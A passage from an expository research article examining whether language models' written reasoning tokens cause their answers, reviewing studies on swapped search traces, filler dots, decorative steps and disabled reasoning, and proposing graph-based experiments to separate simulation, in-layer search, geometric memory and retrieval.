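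The swapped traces are a much stronger test. None of the third model's traces was valid for the maze it had to solve, yet on familiar mazes it did slightly better than the model with correct traces, and in the caves it did ten times better. The model trained without traces solved hardly any. This shows that the text can help even when it doesn't describe a search of the problem at hand.

The tokens might still provide computation. An A\* trace can run to thousands of tokens, and each gives the layers another position where they can work on the maze. For instance, they could merge sets of reachable cells, as Saparov and colleagues' models did with sets of reachable nodes. The benefit could also come from training, if learning to predict neighbouring cells teaches a model how grids work and makes the solutions easier to learn. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, because the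 models that wrote traces had also trained on them.

Equal accuracy also doesn't mean the two trace-writing models work the same way. The contents of a swapped trace never help predict the solution, so training doesn't reward the model for using them. A correct trace contains the route, which a model can learn to copy. The cave results fit that account, since a model that relies on its trace should fail when the trace is wrong, while one that ignores its trace should not. Still, the swapped-trace model shows that a transformer can write something that looks exactly like a search and find its answer by other means.

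### Dots in place of reasoning

A more extreme test replaces the reasoning with text that has no content. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small model to solve a puzzle called 3SUM with only a row of dots between the question and the answer. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to ten in both positions.

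A written solution lists the sums of all six pairs, which are 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The last sum needs 10 to complete it, and 10 is in the original list. With dots, the model can do the same work without writing out the sums. At each dot, one layer adds up a pair and the next layer checks whether a third string completes it. At the answer token, the model then checks whether any dot found a match. The four-layer model reached 100% accuracy with dots, while models without them did poorly despite training for five times as many steps.

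No pair in this puzzle needs the result of another, so the model can compute at all the dots at once. The dots add parallel computation but no sequential steps. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the lower layers as the name of a node can. A model with 60 layers therefore still runs only 60 layers in series, however many dots it writes. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots remains within TC⁰, even if the number of dots grows as a power of the input length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a similar theorem, under which dots can replace a chain of thought only on tasks that the model can do in parallel.

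Learning to use dots was also difficult. Pfau and colleagues' model learned to use them only when its training examples spelled out the parallel solution, pair by pair. It did not learn from written solutions in which each step depended on earlier results, as most human reasoning does. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, performed no better with dots.

Many newer models answer more accurately when given filler text, even without special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler and had them answer without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The gains were small compared with those from real reasoning on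 the same problems.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what happens at the filler positions. One of their tasks is to solve a short system of equations, such as finding 3*y* − 79 when *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21. The model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, from 31.1% to 61.0%.

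The researchers then decoded the activations at each layer as if they were the model's output. Without filler, the intermediate values all appeared at the answer position, with the first ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it down. These results show the contrast between width and serial steps in a large model.

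The model's answer does depend on the keys and values cached at the dots' positions. Brauer and colleagues copied them from one problem to another with the same arithmetic but a different *y*. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of candidate answers to the second. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it became the first problem's answer in only 6.4%.

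Filler tokens can help a model without computing anything about the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler in one model, Qwen3-235B, from attending to anything before it, including the question. The improvement remained on multiplication problems given without worked examples. They suggest that filler may sometimes help by shifting token positions or redistributing attention.

Filler probably doesn't explain the long Blocksworld plans. It could in theory, because the dots could provide the positions that pointer doubling needs, but models do far less with filler in practice. Brauer and colleagues cite a result by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Those questions concern facts stored in the weights, so the comparison with towers is loose, but a model that usually fails at three hops with filler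 is unlikely to manage 309.

### Which written steps affect the answer

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of single steps in reasoning that models had written themselves. They altered a step by adding small random amounts to its numbers, then cut the trace off right after it. They then added the words "The final result is" and recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to its original final answer.

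They do this with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and again with all the earlier steps altered too, which tests whether the step can lead to the answer without their support. The score averages the two effects:

score = ½ (|*p*(intact, intact) − *p*(intact, altered)| + |*p*(altered, intact) − *p*(altered, altered)|)

The first word in each bracket describes the earlier steps and the second describes the step under test. If altering the step lowers the probability from 90% to 50% in one case and from 30% to 10% in the other, the score is 0.3.

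Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. A few steps had most of the influence. In a seven-billion-parameter model working on harder competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

The method is likely to underrate the steps of a long search, because the model has to answer immediately. Suppose a model is tracing a tower of 309 blocks and the researchers stop it at the hundredth. If its layers can't follow the other 209 links, it can only guess the top block, whether the hundredth name is right or wrong. That step would score close to zero, even though an error there would have sent the rest of the trace up the wrong tower. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps score higher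 on average.

They also deleted steps from finished traces and had the model answer again. Removing the lowest-scoring half did little harm, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy. But once a search is complete, few of its earlier steps are needed to give the answer. For example, when a trace has reached the top block, one could delete all the blocks below it and still read off which block to lift first, even though the model needed those lines to reach the top block.

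Retraining provides better evidence that some of the text was unnecessary from the start. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces after removing the lowest-scoring half of each. The model still solved 88% of MATH problems while using 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, a reduction of one third. The paper's abstract reports a 66% reduction, but that is about the share of tokens that remained.

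How much of the text matters also depends on the problem. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that probes can detect a model's final answer while it is still writing its reasoning. How often they can do this varies with the difficulty of the task. Stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' ring puzzle, by contrast, probes found almost nothing until the written steps had completed a path. We therefore can't infer much about the role of the text in a long search from a competition problem that a model can nearly solve in its layers.

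### Planning with the reasoning switched off

Removing the reasoning altogether is the bluntest intervention, but the attempt can fail. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), providers ignored the request to turn reasoning off for eight of the model pairs tested, so researchers have to check how many reasoning tokens a model used.

In their July 2026 planning study, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B with its thinking mode on and off on the same 800 questions. Accuracy was 62.0% with thinking and 47.8% without. The worked examples in the prompt included reasoning only in the thinking version, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the model's own reasoning text.

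A second experiment in the same study tested more directly whether the content of text matters. It used questions about which facts can ever become true in a puzzle, and added a list of reachable facts to the prompt. A complete list raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 55.4% to 70.0%. A partial list lowered it to 36.9%, perhaps because the model treated missing facts as impossible. A false list that supported the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 22.8 percentage points for this model and 28.5 for Gemma-4-12B. Irrelevant text of the same length made no measurable difference. The lists were in the prompt, not in the models' own reasoning, and a model may rely more on its prompt than on its reasoning. But these models clearly use the meaning of intermediate results when they have them.

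Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance on larger random graphs without its reasoning, the largest effect of removal in a path-finding task. On tasks that their theory classes as easy, such as finding the largest number in a list, models were nearly perfect with or without reasoning. So removing reasoning hurt accuracy where the theory predicts that a model needs intermediate steps. When they turned off the internal reasoning and told GPT-5.2 to think step by step in its visible answer, it wrote out a graph search.

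These results show that the model needs its reasoning tokens to solve the task, but removing them takes away both the words and the positions they occupy. Replacing the words with dots would keep only the positions, but Tomlinson and colleagues didn't include that test. Theory suggests that dots wouldn't be enough for large graphs.

Newer models can also do more without reasoning text. With no reasoning tokens, GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions that need four or five dependent steps, such as recalling a fact and using it to find the next. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, fails most of the same questions. A short path-finding problem that required written steps in 2025 may no longer require them, so tests that remove the reasoning text need problems with more dependent steps than current models can complete within their layers.

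### Approximate retrieval

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University ran the swapped-trace experiment, describes reasoning models as performing "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his explanation, reasoning tokens help because they fill the context with material that makes the model more likely to produce text resembling the solutions it was trained on, not because they record a procedure. He compares this to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

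This explanation competes with both of those considered so far. It involves no state that each step updates. Models do represent similar pieces of text by similar vectors, but the resulting geometry reflects resemblances across the training data, not the distances between nodes in the problem.

The idea that models navigate a stored map can easily explain why some written steps don't affect the answer and why meaningless tokens can help. It also fits the way some models fail when a problem looks unfamiliar. Palod and colleagues' maze model failed on empty grids, and DeepSeek R1 failed on Blocksworld problems with random names.

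Retrieval less easily explains how models solve problems whose answers cannot be in the training data. Every random graph in Tomlinson and colleagues' test was new, as was every maze that the swapped-trace model solved. A model could retrieve a familiar method, but it would still have to apply that method to the links in the prompt. If it does so one link at a time, using each result to find the next, it is simulating an algorithm, wherever it learned the steps. Retrieval would then explain where the method came from, but the tokens would still have the role described by the simulation hypothesis.

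Kambhampati also argues that models are unlikely to work through a problem step by step before answering, because "that's a much harder task than just guessing the solution". But guessing is the harder task for path-star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned to write the path backwards step by step but did not learn to name the right branch at once.

Stechly and colleagues speculate that, for a given problem, some additional text raises the model's chance of solving it, and that training teaches the model to write that text. They call this more general version of the idea prompt augmentation. It is almost certainly true, but it rules out very little. A faithful record of a search is also text that raises the chance of success, so prompt augmentation is compatible with simulation unless one adds that the meaning of the text is irrelevant. The false lists in Huang and colleagues'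 experiment are evidence against that addition, at least for the models they tested.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, dismisses this kind of criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that a well-known negative result from Apple reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The researchers the magazine interviewed all accepted that failures of small open models may not carry over to the newest systems.

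That is a good reply to claims about what models can't do. Kimi K3.1 or GPT-6.2 may succeed where R1 failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already solved more Blocksworld problems with disguised wording than with the original wording. It is a weaker reply to claims about how models solve problems, because a higher score is compatible with any of the three explanations. Some of the findings have also persisted in larger and newer models. About a third of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, were decorative by Zhao and colleagues' measure. The ability to benefit from filler appeared only in models newer than those Pfau and colleagues discussed, so in this respect recent models depend less on meaningful text than earlier ones did.

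The swapped-trace result transfers least, because it required training a model from scratch on traces that were useless by design. Reinforcement learning on final answers reinforces whatever text raises a model's success rate, and on a long search, a correct record of the state would plausibly do so.

As evidence, Bubeck says that anyone can read the chain of thought behind OpenAI's proof about the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, and see the model reasoning as a human would. But OpenAI published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original text would not settle whether the model reasoned that way, because the swapped-trace model's output also reads like a competent search.

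## Experiments that would separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need tests on which they predict different results. Each column of this table describes a model that relies on one mechanism alone:

| Test | Simulation in text | Search inside the layers | Geometric memory | Approximate retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid reasoning tokens | fails unless the path is short | works up to a limit | works, even on long paths | works on familiar problems |
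| Lengthen the paths | branch choice slowly gets worse | little change, then a sharp drop | little change while branches stay well separated | depends on the training data |
| Add branches | little change | little change | branch choice gets worse | depends on the training data |
| Swap two links deep in the graph | trace changes course at the swap | choice changes if the swap is within reach | choice changes only if the map does | choice often stays the same |
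| Edit one written node | later steps follow the edit | choice stays the same | choice stays the same | later steps follow whatever looks familiar |
| Remove the map's broad directions | little change | little change | choice falls towards a guess | little change |

Approximate retrieval makes the vaguest predictions because outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data. Blocksworld is certainly in it, and path-star puzzles have been public since 2024. Changing the names in a puzzle doesn't solve the problem, since models can still match it to the original.

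A better experiment would change a rule, for example by stating in the prompt that "(on b34 b3)" means b3 is on b34, the opposite of the usual meaning. A model that retrieves familiar solutions should then often produce a plan that would be correct under the usual meaning. If a model follows the new rule over hundreds of blocks, that would be evidence against retrieval of whole solutions, though the model might still have retrieved the general method.

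### Path length and the number of branches

If each written step is right with probability 0.999 and a single mistake ruins the trace, a trace of *n* steps succeeds with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Accuracy on whole plans would fall in this way under every explanation, since even a model with a perfect map can make mistakes while writing out the nodes. Researchers therefore have to score the branch choice separately from the rest of the path. In the Blocksworld study, they would check only which block the model lifts first. The failed plans of optimal length would probably pass this test.

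If the model uses a map, the branch choice is a single comparison. Suppose it samples its first node at random according to its output probabilities, and the right branch outscores each of the others by a margin *m*. The softmax formula for retrieving one fact from a list then applies, with the number of branches, *d*, in place of the number of facts:

1 / (1 + (*d* − 1)*e*⁻ᵐ)

With a margin of 7, the model would choose correctly 99% of the time among 10 branches, 92% among 100 and 52% among 1,000. The formula doesn't include path length.

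More branches or longer paths also mean more links, which makes each lookup harder. To avoid this, researchers can keep the number of links fixed and compare a few long branches with many short ones. With the same numbers as above, the two explanations then predict opposite results for the branch choice:

| Graph with 1,000 links | Written search from the leaf | Comparison on a map |
|---|---|---|
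| 10 branches of 100 links | about 90% | 99% |
| 100 branches of 10 links | 99% | 92% |

Real models will fit these predictions less neatly. If a model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate on a 1,000-step trace rises from 37% to 90%, so a nearly flat curve doesn't rule out a written search. The margin on a map may also shrink as the leaf gets farther from the root.

Researchers can measure both quantities in an open-weight model. The output scores at the root give the margin. A graph with a single path gives the error rate per lookup, because the model has no branches to choose between. Rameshkumar and colleagues ran such a test on paths of up to 1,536 links. With these measurements, researchers could predict branch-choice accuracy under each explanation before running the main experiment.

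### Facts in the prompt or in the weights

The main experiment would independently vary whether the graph is in the prompt or in the weights, and whether the model may write reasoning before it answers. To put a graph in the weights, researchers would fine-tune an open-weight reasoning model on every link of one large graph, in both directions. For the prompt condition, they would give the same model a graph of the same shape with new names.

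If the model needs reasoning for graphs in the prompt but not for graphs in its weights, that would extend Noroozizadeh and colleagues' finding in small transformers to a large language model. It would also be evidence against a useful map in the KV cache. If the model needs reasoning in both conditions, it is probably not using a map for either. If it chooses the right branch at 300 hops from a prompt alone, without writing out any reasoning, then written search is unnecessary, but the model could be using either a map or pointer doubling inside its layers.

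Forbidding reasoning is a crude test, because a model that can answer without the text may still use the text when it has it. Aswal and colleagues make this point about latent reasoning, where a model may have several internal ways of reaching the same answer. One of their models, trained on a reordered curriculum, even improved from 30.8% to 39.1% on arithmetic problems when they removed its latent steps.

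Failure without reasoning is ambiguous too, because the model may use the text for something other than search. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on a version of Blocksworld with misleading action names. As the model wrote, its internal vectors for the actions gradually came to reflect what the actions do in the puzzle. Injecting these refined vectors from successful traces into the early stages of new traces made the model better at solving the puzzle. Without reasoning, such a model might fail because it hasn't yet worked out what the actions mean. The crossed design should therefore use familiar wording for its main comparison and keep disguised versions for a separate test.

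Experiments also need to account for the order of the facts in the prompt. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear" and measured how the activations changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many lists gives a vector from the first fact to the second. Zhou computed such vectors for every pair of positions in lists of four facts and added them to the models' activations on questions about new lists. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the fact at the intended position in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length produced that answer in at most 0.01% of cases.

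These models find a fact partly by where it appears in the prompt. If a prompt listed the links of each branch together, activations that reflect list order could look like a map of the branches. Researchers should reshuffle the links for every prompt and check that any apparent map matches the structure of the graph rather than the order of the list.

### Less regular graphs

In a path-star graph, only one route leads to each leaf. On graphs with several routes, a model that searches should make different mistakes from one that uses a map. Suppose the shortest route from start to target has 10 links and the next best has 11. Breadth-first search finds the target after 10 hops and stops, so the longer route doesn't affect the result. A model that compares approximate distances on a map could easily confuse the two routes, but it should have little trouble if the second route has 20 links.

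Cohen, Gromov and colleagues found errors of this kind in small transformers (*Spectral Journey*, 2025). They trained two-layer models to write shortest paths through graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. Each prompt listed the graph's links in random order, with new node labels every time. The best model solved 99.42% of the test problems, all on graphs it had never seen. The failures mostly came from graphs with many routes only slightly longer than the shortest, and longer paths were not necessarily harder.

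The activations also looked like a map. After the first layer, the vectors for the links were arranged much as in a map made from the graph's broad patterns. In the second layer, some attention heads attended to links at the current node and others to links at the target. Cohen and colleagues turned these findings into an ordinary program that always takes the link closest on the map to one that touches the target. The program solved 99.32% of the same problems.

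This is the best evidence so far that a transformer can build a map from a prompt and plan with it. But the graphs were tiny, and the evidence that the model uses the map is indirect. Cohen and colleagues did not alter the link vectors to see whether the route changed, and a program with similar accuracy could work differently from the model.

Another approach is to use graphs where a map would not help. On a grid or a ring, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues vary slowly from node to node, so a few of them locate each node fairly well. In a large random graph where every node has three links, these eigenvectors look much like noise and give little information about distance. But searching such a graph is also harder, because the number of nodes within reach roughly doubles with every hop.

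A fairer version would keep the path-star graph and add links of a second kind, such as "b7 is beside b203", that the model should ignore. These extra links would join nodes of the same branch in one condition and random nodes in different branches in the other. A model that looks up only the relevant links should do about equally well in both. A map built from which nodes appear together would separate the branches more clearly in the first condition and much less clearly in the second, so equal performance would count against such a map.

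A model that follows an extra link by mistake stays in the right branch in the first condition but leaves it in the second. Before counting a large gap as evidence for a map, researchers would need to measure how often the model makes this mistake on questions about single links, then calculate how much of the gap it explains.

### Swapping links

Suppose node 5 is a leaf in the branch that starts with 7, and node 2 is a leaf in the branch that starts with 4. If researchers cut both branches in the middle and swap the lower halves, 5 moves to the branch that starts with 4. Only two links change and every node keeps its number of links, as in the swaps Cheng and Zhang used on their latent models. A model that keeps choosing 7 must be relying on something other than the route.

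In an open-weight model, researchers could also combine the caches of the two prompts, taking the keys and values at the two changed links from the edited prompt and the rest from the original.

A written search that starts at 5 would trace the lower half of the branch, reach the changed link and cross to the branch that starts with 4, which gives the new answer. A map would give the old answer, because the model computed the positions of 5, 7 and 4 from the original prompt and they are still in the cache. A search inside the layers would give the old answer if the model joined the links while processing the list, and the new answer if it joined them afterwards.

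They should also run the reverse version, in which everything except those two links comes from the changed prompt. The predictions then switch to 7 for a written search and 4 for a map. A mixed cache never occurs in normal use, so it might disrupt the model. Running both versions guards against mistaking that disruption for evidence, because disruption would produce scattered errors and is very unlikely to produce the predicted branch both times.

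For a graph stored in the weights, researchers could briefly train the model on the two new links. The model might then recall both links and follow them in its written reasoning, but still choose the old branch when it had to answer at once. That would mean training had updated the table of links but not yet the map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that a geometric memory may be hard to edit because changing one fact affects the positions of many nodes.

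### Editing a written node

In the small path-star graph from the introduction, a model looking for node 5 might write "5, 1" and then look up which node leads to 1. Researchers could replace the 1 with 9 as soon as the model writes it, then let the model continue. If the model is searching in text, it should next write 4, the node that leads to 9, and begin its answer with 4. If it has already chosen 7 from a stored map or inside its layers, its answer should still begin with 7.

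A model may also correct the false step from 9 to 5. This is evidence for neither explanation, because the correction could come from a stored map or from one more lookup. Researchers should therefore count separately how often the model follows the edit, corrects it, or ignores it and gives the original answer. Ignoring the edit is the strongest evidence against simulation in text.

The edit also has to come during the first pass through the branch, before the model has written the result anywhere else. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step in a finished chain of reasoning rarely has a meaningful effect. It attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. The published summary of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning lists the same tower several times, so changing one of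 those lists would probably do little.

This test requires the full reasoning trace, so it can't be run on models that show only summaries. It works best on paths too long for the model to trace in a single forward pass, because the model may not need its written search for shorter ones.

### Moving a node on the map

Probes can find information that a model does not use. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), the activations of models trained on plans sometimes distinguished valid from invalid actions even when the output probabilities did not. A pattern that suggests one mechanism can also have another cause, as did the signs of breadth-first search in Aswal and colleagues' control model. In another of their models, changing the order of the training stages reversed the pattern even though the mechanism was still there.

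To test whether a model uses its map, researchers could remove from the node vectors the broad directions that separate the branches. If the model could still recall single links but could no longer choose the right branch, it was probably using the map. If it chose branches as well as before, that would be evidence against its using the map. If it lost both abilities, the result would be hard to interpret. A geometric memory stores the links in the same vectors, so both abilities should suffer, but they would also suffer if the intervention had damaged the model more generally.

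A more specific test is to move a leaf instead of erasing its position, by adding the average difference between the vectors of two branches to the leaf's vector. If the model relies on the map, it should choose one particular wrong branch, an error that general damage is unlikely to produce.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues ran a similar experiment on whole graphs. They measured the average difference between Llama-3.1-8B's activations for walks on a grid and for walks on a ring that used the same words. Adding this difference to the activations for a ring prompt moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards those for the grid. A random vector of the same length and a vector computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels both had almost no effect. Any experiment that moves leaves should include both controls.

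They also checked whether the model was only copying pairs of words it had seen together. When they replaced the whole activation at the last word with one from a grid prompt, the model's scores also rose for grid links that the ring prompt had never shown, though only in late layers. The average-difference vector was much less effective for these links. A test of whether a map can guide planning should include branch choices many links away, well beyond direct neighbours.

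### When a model uses both

A model could use a rough map to decide which branch to try first and then check that branch in its reasoning tokens. This is hard to detect on a path-star graph, where the model can avoid the choice by tracing backwards from the leaf. The test needs a graph that forks in both directions, so that the model has to explore branches whichever end it starts from.

Suppose there are ten branches, and checking one takes about 100 written nodes. Without a map, the model tries them in random order and finds the right one after 5.5 branches on average, or 550 nodes. Now suppose a map makes its first choice right 80% of the time, and that it tries the rest in random order when the first choice is wrong. The average is then:

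0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 branches

The trace would be about 200 nodes long instead of 550.

Without reasoning, such a model would choose the right branch about 80% of the time. With reasoning, it would do better because it could reject a bad first choice. Removing the map's broad directions would make its traces almost three times as long but would hardly change its final accuracy, as long as errors in the wrong branches don't affect the answer. Editing the written check to show the right branch ending at the wrong leaf would make the model abandon that branch and try another.

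A model that relies only on its map would not respond to the edited check. One that searches only in text would not write longer traces after losing its map. If the traces got longer and the model also abandoned the edited branch, it would be using both mechanisms.

A model could also make a good first choice by searching inside its layers, as in Ma and Sojoudi's models with look-ahead. If so, the first choice should become no better than a guess as soon as the target is beyond the look-ahead distance, whereas a map would probably become unreliable more gradually.

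### Experiments on existing language models

Researchers have already run parts of this programme on open-weight language models. *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025) studied Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained for reasoning. Most of the interventions used the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The researchers grouped Phi-4's activations into 50 clusters and found that many matched recognisable steps in the text, such as computing a distance or checking a result. They then turned some of these clusters into vectors and injected them while Phi-4 was writing.

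The text changed as expected. A vector for generating paths increased the number of paths Phi-4 wrote by 143.9%, and one for going to the nearest city increased the share of nearest-city paths by 56.1%. Vectors for comparing and verifying increased the number of checks roughly sevenfold or eightfold. These are the largest effects across several layers and strengths, so typical effects were smaller. Phi-4-Reasoning also used steps such as verification more often than Phi-4.

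The experiment shows that internal activations control which steps of a procedure a model writes, as one would expect if the model is running an algorithm. It doesn't show that the answer depends on the results of those steps, because the researchers changed which operations the model performed rather than the nodes it had written down. They also didn't look for a stored map of the problem.

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how closely Llama-3.1-8B's layers follow standard search algorithms. They treated each layer as one step and took the two nodes with the most similar vectors in that layer as the link explored at that step. On average, only 18% of the steps matched a breadth-first search in the right order, and 24% matched a depth-first search. Llama-3.1-70B didn't fit either search closely.

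This counts against a search that follows one link per layer. But pointer doubling and merging reachable sets would fail the same test, because they extend many paths at once and don't visit nodes in any such order.

None of these studies swapped links deep in a graph or replaced a node in the middle of a written search, the two tests that would separate the explanations most directly. Bohnet and colleagues call for work on models' internal attention and on graphs other than path-stars. Researchers outside Google would have to do that work on open-weight models, and the results might not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro. The branch-choice scores and the comparison of a few long branches with many short ones need only a model's answers, so researchers could also run those tests on Gemini to see whether it behaves like the open models.
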